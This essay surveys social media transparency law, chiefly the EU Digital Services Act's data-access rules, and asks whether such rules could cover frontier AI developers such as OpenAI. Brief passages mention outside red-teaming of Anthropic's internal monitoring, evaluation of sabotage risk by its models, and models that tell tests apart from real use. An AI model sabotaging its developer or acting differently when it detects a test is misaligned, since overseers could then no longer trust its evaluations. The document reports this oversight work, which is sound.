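# Transparency rules for social media and whether they can be adapted to frontier AI

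## What platform transparency laws do and what frontier AI developers hold

Platform transparency laws compel companies that run large online services to give information to outsiders. The European Union has the most developed one in force, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and its Article 40 gives regulators and researchers a legal way to obtain platform data. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand figures from platforms, and a 2025 act created powers to set up a scheme to give researchers access to data as well. US senators have introduced successive versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) since December 2021, but Congress has not passed it.

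Legislators wrote these rules with social media in mind. A newer question is whether similar rules could work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. This question became partly practical in August 2026, when the European Commission brought OpenAI's ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the DSA. Much of the answer depends on what information AI developers hold and how similar it is to what platforms hold.

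### What the public pages leave out

Anyone can open Facebook or TikTok, but ranking software picks and orders the posts for each account, using what the company knows about that person. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that users therefore see different things and have little basis for comparing their experiences. A researcher who sets up a test account learns only what the platform shows that account.

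Public posts lack exposure data, which shows who saw what and why. A post shows its text, its date and perhaps a count of likes, but not how many fourteen-year-olds saw it, or how many of them looked for it and how many were shown it by the ranking software. The company has those figures or can compute them.

A company can also run experiments, changing the product for some users and comparing them with users for whom it stayed the same. An outsider who finds that heavy Instagram users are unhappier than light users cannot easily tell whether the app made them unhappy or unhappy people use it more. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, described one such experiment. In 2020, scientists at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people deactivated the two apps. According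 to internal documents that American school districts cite in their suit against Meta, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped the study and kept the result quiet. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs chose what to quote from the documents, and Meta opposes unsealing them, so nobody outside the case can check either account.

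Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Facebook's regulators could see some of the harm but had no means of finding its cause. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021) compares them to a transport department that may watch cars on the highway but may not ride in one or crash-test it.

### How voluntary access shrank

For a time, researchers got around part of this problem by using application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside programs request data from a platform in bulk. Companies offered APIs mainly so that other firms would build apps, and no law required platforms to keep them open.

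The first big retreat followed a privacy scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy for American political campaigns, wanted Facebook profiles so it could predict voters' personalities. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the American consumer-protection agency, the firm partnered with a developer whose app still used an early version of Facebook's API. That version gave apps data about their users and also about those users' Facebook friends, even if the friends had never used the app. At least 250,000 people used the developer's app, which collected names and other details from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook had introduced a version without this feature in 2014 but had let existing apps keep using the old one for longer.

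In April 2018 Facebook announced much tighter limits on its APIs. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, the media scholar Bruns (2018) objected that they hurt genuine research, and he expected other platforms to follow. His later paper, *After the 'APIcalypse'*, included Twitter among the platforms that had restricted API access.

Twitter nevertheless remained the easiest large platform to study. From 2021 it ran a free academic programme that let qualified researchers retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. Stokel-Walker (2023), in *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*, counted more than 17,500 academic papers since 2020 that drew on the platform's data. In February 2023 the company ended free access. It first mentioned a basic tier at $100 a month, but within weeks headlines gave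 a price of $42,000 a month. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which traced access at four platforms from 2018 to 2024, gives a later price of $5,000 a month for a million posts, a tenth of the monthly volume academics had once received free. Reddit began charging $0.24 per thousand requests in July 2023, or about $12,000 a year for what Burnat and Davidson consider a typical research project.

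Privacy explains the 2018 cuts reasonably well but the 2023 cuts less well, since charging for posts does not protect the people who wrote them. Burnat and Davidson also rated commercial partners' access as "extensive" at all four platforms at the end of 2024.

On August 14, 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists, watchdog groups and academics follow how public posts spread across Facebook and Instagram (*CrowdTangle*, 2024). Ortutay (2024) reported that researchers and nonprofits protested when Meta announced the closure. Meta now offers its Content Library instead, which it describes as a source of high-quality data designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards. Applicants must belong to a qualified academic or nonprofit institution, which shuts out most commercial newsrooms. OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*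 (2024) called the new access far more limited and reported that hundreds of researchers considered the replacement insufficient.

A British taskforce on researcher access reached a similar conclusion about the field as a whole in September 2026. It found that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. However, in July 2026 X (formerly Twitter) promised eligible researchers free API access. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, notes that the promise came after a €120 million fine under the DSA and doubts that it will last.

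While the voluntary channels narrowed, leaks revealed some information that those channels had never provided. Haugen had taken internal documents with her, and the press published stories based on them as the "Facebook Papers". The documents included research in which Facebook's own staff concluded that Instagram worsened body-image problems among teenage girls. In her statement, Haugen asked Congress for full access to data for research that Facebook did not direct. Senators released PATA as a discussion draft two months later. Their announcement, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Coons, Klobuchar Announce Legislation to Ensure Transparency at Social Media Platforms*, cited the leak as evidence that a law was needed. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who supported the bill, said there that the public should not have to wait for whistleblowers.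 The senators formally introduced the bill on December 21, 2022, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to provide public with transparency* (2022), and two senators reintroduced it in January 2026.

### Who receives the information

"Transparency" covers several quite different arrangements, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. A useful way to distinguish them is by who gets the information.

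Anyone can read what a company publishes. The current version of PATA would require platforms to publish a library of advertisements, statistics on content moderation, data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms, according to *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Journalists can use this material to compare companies or catch one in a false claim, and users can use it to decide whether to stay. But competitors and abusers can read it too, so a company will leave out anything private or commercially sensitive, and readers who notice a gap can't make the company fill it.

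A regulator can issue an information order, which is a binding demand for answers or records, and can receive secrets that would be unsafe to publish. It can also act on what it finds by imposing fines or ordering changes to a product. But it must know what to ask for, and companies may fight the request. *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Meta, TikTok and X were challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on content moderation.

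The DSA lets "vetted researchers" use non-public data for a stated project of their own. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep data secure. They can test whether a product causes a harm that neither the company nor the regulator had thought to investigate, and publish the results for other scientists to challenge, but they have no power to order anyone to act. Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid automated data collection, so a related protection, the safe harbour, would shield researchers who collect public data themselves.

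An auditor checks a company's claims against its records, usually inside the company and under a duty of confidence. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) notes that the DSA already requires audits of social media companies and suggests that AI companies could face a similar requirement. An audit can settle whether a safeguard exists and works as the company describes. But the public usually sees only the conclusion, and an auditor told to check one set of claims may never look at the others.

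Some AI developers have voluntarily given outsiders this kind of access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave internal documents to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and answered its questions about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. On another occasion, Anthropic chose to let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities that no outsider could have found from a published summary.

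### What an AI developer does, and the records it keeps

To train a frontier model, a developer gathers and filters a very large body of text, images and other data, then runs it through a neural network, a web of connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, explains that whenever the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better. Further rounds of training shape how the finished model responds to people. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

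This stage leaves the developer with the training data, any notes it kept on where the data came from and what the filters removed, logs of the computing power used and, most importantly, the model's weights. Social media platforms have nothing quite like the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, so most leading developers guard them closely. Some publish them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall a model after that.

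Developers test a model after training or, more often, during it. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators try to find out what the model can do, including whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to defeat them. The resulting records include scores, transcripts of test sessions, reports from the people who attacked the safeguards, and the decisions managers made based on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also says that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Anyone judging a test result therefore needs to know how the developer ran the test.

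Then the company uses the model internally. "Internal deployment" usually refers to systems available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues prefer to include any model that does "privileged tasks" there, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The narrower definition would miss these models, though they may be doing safety-critical work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development.

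Developers' records of internal use show which jobs the models do, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Developers also keep access lists, alerts from monitoring software, and logs of incidents in which a model did something it should not have. Few outsiders see these records. The governance primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies deploy AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this gap matters even if every released product is safe, because companies use models internally before releasing them, and choices made at that stage determine which products exist later and how soon.

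The last stage, release, is the most like running a social media platform. The developer offers the model as a chatbot, or through an API for other companies to build on, and often publishes a "system card" that summarises its tests. It then collects user conversations, reports of abuse, records of which requests its safeguards blocked, and more incident logs. But Appel points out that a chatbot usually serves one person at a time, and that its moderation mostly happens before the user sees anything, often without the user noticing. A researcher can put questions to the same model but has no public page on which to read other people's conversations. The other records described above concern the model itself and the company's handling of it, and many of them exist before release.

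### Four views on what to do

In 2024, Appel described the debate as a split between people who would extend existing laws to AI and people who wanted entirely new ones. There are now more positions. Some people think governments should apply existing law to AI companies, whether platform law such as the DSA or the general powers of consumer-protection and other agencies. Others want a new digital regulator with authority over both platforms and AI services, and with the power to open both to independent research. Advocates of a separate law for frontier AI argue that the most capable models pose dangers different enough from those of social media to need their own duties on testing, security and internal use. Opponents of compelled disclosure argue that it threatens free speech, privacy, security or trade secrets, and that companies should decide for themselves what to share.

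## How the European Union opens platform data to regulators and researchers

Whether platform law could serve as a model for frontier AI depends on what data it makes companies hand over, to whom and how fast. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), regulators can demand the data they need to check that a company is obeying the law. Researchers approved by a regulator can get non-public data for a particular project, and a wider group can get data that is already visible on the service. These access rights support the DSA's wider set of duties.

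### Duties of the largest services

A platform or search engine that reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, enters the DSA's strict tier only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If a company doesn't disclose its user numbers, the Commission may use any other information it has to designate it, under the final text that the Council of the European Union (2022) circulated before official publication.

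At least once a year, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. It must also do so before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA has no one-sentence definition of systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
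- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health or minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The list covers harm from both the design of a service and the way people use it, such as a feed that pushes extreme dieting videos at teenagers or a network of fake accounts that outsiders run. It also covers foreseeable harm. Companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but Article 34 sets no threshold above which a harm becomes systemic. Most public complaints about social media would fit on the list. This breadth helps researchers, because Article 40 gives them data only for studying these risks or what companies do about them.

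Article 35 requires the company to respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which might include changing its recommendation software or adding age checks. Every year it must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance. The auditor can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor also makes recommendations, and the company has a month to set out how it will follow them or why it won't.

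The company must publish the risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material and anything that would weaken the security of its service, but it must give regulators the full version and explain what it removed. The public therefore reads the company's account of its risks and the opinion of an auditor the company paid, and outsiders need data of their own to check either one.

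### What regulators can demand

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that applies the DSA. The important one for a company is its "Coordinator of establishment", in the country where the company has its main EU base or legal representative. For companies based in Ireland, this is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

Under Article 40(1), both that Coordinator and the Commission can require data that they need to monitor and assess compliance. They must give reasons and a reasonable deadline, and may use the data only for that purpose. The introductory passages of an EU law, called recitals, help courts interpret it but create no duties themselves. Examples in Recital 96 include data on how accurately moderation software works, how the company tests its recommendation systems and, where appropriate, the algorithms and their training data. Under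 the same recital, regulators should not use these requests to find out whether individual users have broken some other law.

Article 40(3), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 40 DSA*, also requires platforms and search engines to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithmic systems when either regulator asks. Without such explanations, the data would often be of little use. An official with millions of rows of ranking scores may still not know why the software ranked one video above another, but the engineers who built it can at least describe what they designed it to optimise.

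The Commission has stronger powers when it investigates a possible breach. It can order a company to provide information under threat of fines, interview people who consent, and inspect the company's premises. During an inspection, officials may copy records, seal rooms, question staff and require the company to explain its algorithms and data handling. The Commission can also bring in outside experts and order a company to preserve documents. If users face serious damage, it can impose interim measures before the investigation ends.

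The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving misleading answers or refusing an inspection. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and if the Commission finds them good enough, it can make them binding and close the case without a fine.

### Data that is already visible

Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to data that is "publicly accessible" on the service's interface. Recital 98 mentions the number of reactions, shares and comments on content from public pages, public groups and public figures. Companies must provide the data in real time where technically possible.

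Researchers do not need a university post to use this right, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that their request is necessary and proportionate. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, so a linguist tracking slang on TikTok would probably not qualify. *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025), published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, treats people whose data collection the DSA does not cover as a separate category who must look elsewhere for protection.

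A researcher applies directly to the company, and no Coordinator can make the request for them. The company must respond "without undue delay", but Article 40(12) sets no fixed deadline. If the application fails, the researcher can complain to a Coordinator or the Commission. The Commission looks for signs of a systematic failure and does not rule on single cases, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, one of the Commission's own research bodies. The Commission has used Article 40(12) this way against X, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) examine X's fine in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

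It is less clear whether researchers may collect the data themselves if a company's official tool is poor. Article 40(12) obliges companies to "give access", which might only mean opening an API. Under Recital 98, which goes further, companies should not prevent qualifying researchers from using public data. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025) interprets Article 40(12) as allowing these researchers to "scrape", or automatically copy, what the platform displays. On that reading, the DSA contains a partial safe harbour for scraping, and a company could not use its terms of service to block qualifying researchers.

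### Becoming a vetted researcher

Public data doesn't include exposure data, internal experiments or posts that the company has already removed. For these, a researcher needs a Coordinator's approval. Under Article 40(8), the applicants must show that:

- they belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission;
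- they are independent of commercial interests;
- their application discloses who funds the research;
- they can meet the security and confidentiality requirements for the data, and have described how;
- the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate, and the expected results will help people understand systemic risks or judge a company's response to them;
- they will carry out the research for those purposes;
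- they will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

A Coordinator must approve applicants who meet all seven conditions, even if it finds their research uninteresting or politically awkward. Each approval covers one project, so vetted researchers need a new approval for each new one.

The condition on commercial interests may cause the most trouble, since technology companies fund much academic work. *Article 40 DSA*, the guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, requires applicants to show that they are independent of a commercial interest, not just disclose it. The Commission's detailed rules ask for a declaration about interests "relevant to the specific project", so someone who once took a grant from an unrelated company could apparently still qualify.

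The research has to concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can live elsewhere. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* says that the purpose of the research is the only condition with a geographical limit. An American university team could therefore apply for data about European users, but not for data about American teenagers unless those data would help explain a risk in the EU.

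### One request from start to finish

The DSA left the detailed procedure to a delegated act, a secondary law that the European Commission writes under powers the DSA gives it. The Commission adopted the act in July 2025, and it came into force on October 29, 2025 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*. It covers only vetted researchers, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that access to public data remains outside its scope.

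Suppose a team at a German university wants to know how often a video app shows self-harm content to children. The app is in the DSA's strict tier, and the company behind it has its EU base in Dublin. The team can't answer this from public view counts, so it needs exposure data.

To help researchers find out what to ask for, the delegated act requires every company in the strict tier to publish a catalogue describing the data they may request and how the company organises it. The company must also suggest a suitable way to give access to each kind of data. The catalogue should cover data related to the risks in the company's own assessments, but it need not be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out.

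Recital 13 of the delegated act gives examples of data researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product) and archives of moderated content. Recital 97 of the DSA adds the number of views content received before the company removed it. That number would matter a great deal here, since the worst videos may be gone by the time anyone studies them.

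The team decides to ask for three months of records from 50,000 accounts the company believes belong to children in the EU, with the names replaced by codes. For each account, it wants to know which videos the feed showed, how long the child watched each one, and whether the company's moderation software had marked it as self-harm content. It also wants the same records for videos the company later removed.

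The application has to describe the format and scope of the data and, where possible, its specific attributes. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) criticises the level of detail required, given how little researchers can see of a platform's systems. The German team, for example, doesn't know whether the company has a self-harm label or what it is called.

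The team applies through the DSA data access portal, a website that the Commission runs for researchers, companies and Coordinators. It would need a second application to get the same data from another platform. The team can send its application straight to Ireland's Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to Germany's Coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision either way, but it expects a large number of applications and encourages EU researchers to apply first to the Coordinator in their own country.

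Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) from submission to send the company a reasoned request or tell the team why it can't. If it needs longer, it must give the reasons and a new date. Before deciding, it may consult independent experts and data protection authorities.

The Irish regulator also decides how the team will access the data. The company might send files, or the team might have to work in a "secure processing environment", a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data but can't take it away. The secure environment seems likely because children's viewing histories are sensitive. Its operator would have to give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. Legal permission for the access doesn't establish how well these controls protect people.

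The reasoned request then goes to the company with a deadline for access to begin, an end date, the method of access and a summary of the project. Coimisiún na Meán publishes an overview on the portal, where other researchers can see which requests have succeeded. It doesn't publish details of rejected applications, although later applicants could learn from those too.

The company has 15 days to ask for a change to the data request. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of giving access or other data that would serve the same purpose.

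The company might argue that individual viewing records would reveal how its ranking software works, and offer weekly totals for each age group instead. Coimisiún na Meán would then have 15 days to decide. It must consider whether the company has backed up its claim, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the secure environment already deals with it. Weekly totals might show that the average child saw one such video a month, but not that a few hundred children saw dozens every day, so the regulator could reasonably reject the offer. Under recital 21 of the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but they do not automatically justify refusing it.

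A company's claim that the data does not exist is harder to deal with. Coimisiún na Meán should examine whether the company has justified the claim and whether the problem is permanent or temporary. But Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns of a "data stand-off", because the Coordinator and the researcher have little opportunity to verify the claim. The catalogue can't settle the matter, since companies may leave data out of it. The Commission could presumably inspect the company's systems, but it seems unlikely to do so for every disputed request.

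If the company disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to request mediation, which the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, may decline. If the regulator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to appoint a mediator and begin. The mediation can last at most 40 working days. The company pays the full cost, and the regulator may invite the lead researcher to join. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

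The company can go to court at any point. However, according to the Irish guidance, neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly gives it a right to appeal against a reasoned request or to withhold the data. A company that ignored the request would risk a fine from the Commission.

If everyone took the maximum time allowed, these steps would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. That excludes public holidays, extensions, lawsuits and any time the request allows for setting up access. A PhD student could wait that long, but someone studying an election campaign would need to apply long before the campaign's issues were known.

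The company must notify Coimisiún na Meán within three working days of access beginning. It must give the researchers the codebooks and other documents they need to understand the data. It can't ban standard analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules if doing so would hamper the research, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions.

A research team may not reuse the data for a second project, and it would need a new application to add a colleague. It also may not share the data with a journal's reviewers, so they could not check the paper's figures against the original records. Another team could try to repeat the result, but it would have to go through the whole application process to get the same data. If Coimisiún na Meán finds that the researchers no longer meet the conditions, it can end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

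### The dispute over "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Both rely on the definition of personal data in the EU's privacy law, but that definition doesn't settle whether a spreadsheet of view counts or a memo about an experiment qualifies as data.

*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined how companies have tried to fill the gap. The title borrows political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning different groups compete to fix. Annabell compared the legal texts with ten submissions that companies made in late 2024 on the draft delegated act, and with the data catalogues that companies published from November 2025. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then in the strict tier.

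The companies generally preferred narrow definitions of "data", though not always the same one. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the term should cover only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building tools to log what they do not already record.

In the invented case, the team wants to know how often children see self-harm videos. The company may never have calculated this figure, but it could do so by combining its viewing records with its moderation labels. The company can claim that it has nothing to give if "data" means only existing datasets, but not if the term also covers what it can readily work out from its records. Under Recital 21, the "non-existence" of data can justify an objection, but the recital does not specify which meaning applies. The team would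 be wise to ask for the underlying records and do the calculation itself.

Meta's position has some merit, because requiring companies to create data for researchers is more burdensome than requiring them to share data they already have, and some requests could take engineers months. But if companies never have to create data, they can prevent researchers from studying a harm by choosing not to measure it.

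The narrow reading would also exclude much of what made the Facebook Papers important, including research write-ups by the company's own staff, which are not raw quantitative datasets. Recital 13 suggests a broader reading, since it mentions test results and changelogs of moderation systems, but it may not cover all of the company's research. It describes A/B tests of new features before their release, whereas Meta's 2020 study with Nielsen measured what happened when people left Facebook. A researcher could argue that the recital's list only gives examples, and Meta could reply that the study does not resemble them.

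Annabell worries that the companies' approach will become the default and push aside humanities and social science researchers who work with qualitative material. The catalogues partly support this concern. Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and APIs they already offered, and TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. Zalando, the fashion retailer, offered the widest range, including material on A/B tests and moderation, so a broader catalogue is evidently possible. Because a catalogue doesn't limit what people may request, a thin one discourages requests rather than legally preventing them.

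There are good arguments for reading the word "data" broadly. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) calls for a broad reading of the DSA's data access provisions, and Coimisiún na Meán's guidance lets applicants request any type of data if they meet the conditions. A fixed definition would also have dated quickly, and recital 13 acknowledges that the data researchers need may change. But the Irish guidance is not binding, even on Coimisiún na Meán, and recitals only help with interpretation. A company with a lot to lose may well ask a court to decide what the word covers.

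### The British power

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act itself establishes researchers' right to data, the conditions for access and the authority that applies them, whereas the British act leaves most of this to the regulations. Ministers can learn from the EU's experience before they settle the details, but researchers cannot apply for data under the act until ministers make those regulations.

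## The case for applying platform law to AI services

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the act has no category for AI services. Some lawyers and regulators think it can apply to them anyway, because it defines services by what they do. On this view, a service that lets people search the web is a search engine, whether it answers with ten links or a paragraph written by a model. The European Commission took this view on August 31, 2026, when it put ChatGPT in the DSA's strict tier.

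Using an existing law saves years of legislating. The Commission already has investigators, the power to fine and a procedure for giving researchers data. A new law written around today's chatbots might also fail to cover whatever replaces them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see ChatGPT's designation as confirmation that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. They had argued since 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine.

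### What makes a service a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes Article 3(j) of the DSA, which defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" by entering queries on any subject. The service can return results "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be found".

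ChatGPT has had a search function since October 2024. It draws on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners. Website owners can opt out of appearing in it, much as they can with Google. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that these opt-outs don't matter, because the words "in principle" allow for gaps. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The paper also cites Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The recital mentions a chatbot that searches the web and merges the results with its existing knowledge as one way to provide a search engine.

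The words "in any format" are very helpful to the Commission. Google and Bing now show AI-written summaries with their links. If a written answer could not be a search result, Google could presumably leave the category by removing the links and keeping the summaries, even though people would still use it for the same purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Commission had already shown it did not rely on formal labels in December 2025, when it decided who counted as the "provider" of X. But when the piece was published in February 2026, no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

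The word "intermediary" is more of a problem. An intermediary carries or stores other people's material, and the DSA lists three kinds: services that transmit data, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosts, which store it at a user's request. ChatGPT, however, writes new text. Lorente and Gardhouse report the objection of Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) that people who prompt a model request information but can hardly be said to provide it, so the model's maker is not a host. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that a host can lose that status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting what users post, and writing the content goes further than promoting it.

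Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sees a similar difficulty for search engines, which normally lead people to material that others produced. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, he accepts that a search engine may return a summary, but asks where compiling that material ends and editorial work begins.

Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts what its users supply, even if it does not host its own answers. It stores their prompts and their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Custom GPTs are a good example of hosting, but the argument about prompts would also apply to almost any service with a login, since almost all of them store what people type. A simpler reply is that Article 3(j) treats search engines as intermediaries and lets them present results in any format.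 That seems enough when ChatGPT summarises pages it has just found, but it is less convincing when the model writes from what it learned in training. A court could still decide that legislators in 2022 did not have anything like this in mind.

### The designation of ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold for the strict tier. The Commission then had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. It told Jahangir (2025) that the DSA could cover a large language model integrated into a designated service (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*).

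Ten months later the Commission designated ChatGPT itself. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, says all three services had declared at least 45 million users. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission explained its choice of category in a single paragraph. It reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". Until then, Google Search and Bing had been the only search engines in the strict tier.

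The 159.1 million figure is OpenAI's own average for the six months to the end of March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method used to calculate them. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that the figure excludes people who use ChatGPT only to chat, so the total number of Europeans who use ChatGPT must be higher.

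The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid" because it both chats and searches. Lorente and Gardhouse use the word to mean that ChatGPT is part search engine and part platform. They consider it a platform because any registered user can find and use public custom GPTs. The Commission did not designate it as one. Stan (2026) points out a drawback of the platform label in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's answers are someone else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse's approach might avoid this problem because it would base platform status on the custom GPTs, not on the answers.

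OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strict tier's duties, including the yearly risk assessment and audit. It must also set up a compliance team separate from the rest of the business. ChatGPT began showing adverts in Europe in August 2026, so OpenAI also has to publish an archive of them and include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

Some of these duties could change the product. Bassini expects that the Commission could make OpenAI add emergency measures for users at immediate risk. Lemoine told Jahangir that companies that fail to plan for the DSA's pre-launch assessments may release features more slowly in Europe.

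OpenAI has said it is preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The AZB's *ChatGPT Faces Tougher EU Scrutiny Under New Digital Safety Rules*. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but there have been no reports of OpenAI doing so.

### Whether the duties extend beyond search

If the designation covers only web search, it leaves out much of what worries people about chatbots. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. The user is using search, so the DSA should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the DSA may not apply, though misinformation could easily come up in that conversation.

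Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a legal basis for requiring OpenAI to assess the risks of ChatGPT's chat function, even though the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 34(1) tells a designated company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. The chat function is arguably a "related system" because it shares an interface with the search function, and the model decides when to search the web, chooses which sources to use and writes the answer.

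The argument for applying platform law is strongest for the model. OpenAI could hardly explain why ChatGPT gave the wrong polling date without discussing the model that wrote the answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that even if the chat function is not a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how a model's design, "from training data to output ranking", affects the information that people receive. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported that the Commission has also gained powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems.

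Platform law is harder to apply to conversations that never involve a search, such as a teenager confiding in ChatGPT at night. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves note. If being in the same app were enough to make one feature "related" to another, Snapchat's messages would presumably count too. OpenAI's critics can answer that Snapchat's messaging does not produce the public posts, whereas the same model produces ChatGPT's answers both with and without search. The distinction is reasonable, but the Commission has not said whether it accepts it. Bassini also considers the scope of the designation an open question.

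The broader the service whose risks researchers may study, the more non-public data they can ask for. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, told Jahangir that researchers might even claim access to training data or model weights if they needed them to identify a risk. No court has settled that question, and OpenAI would surely resist.
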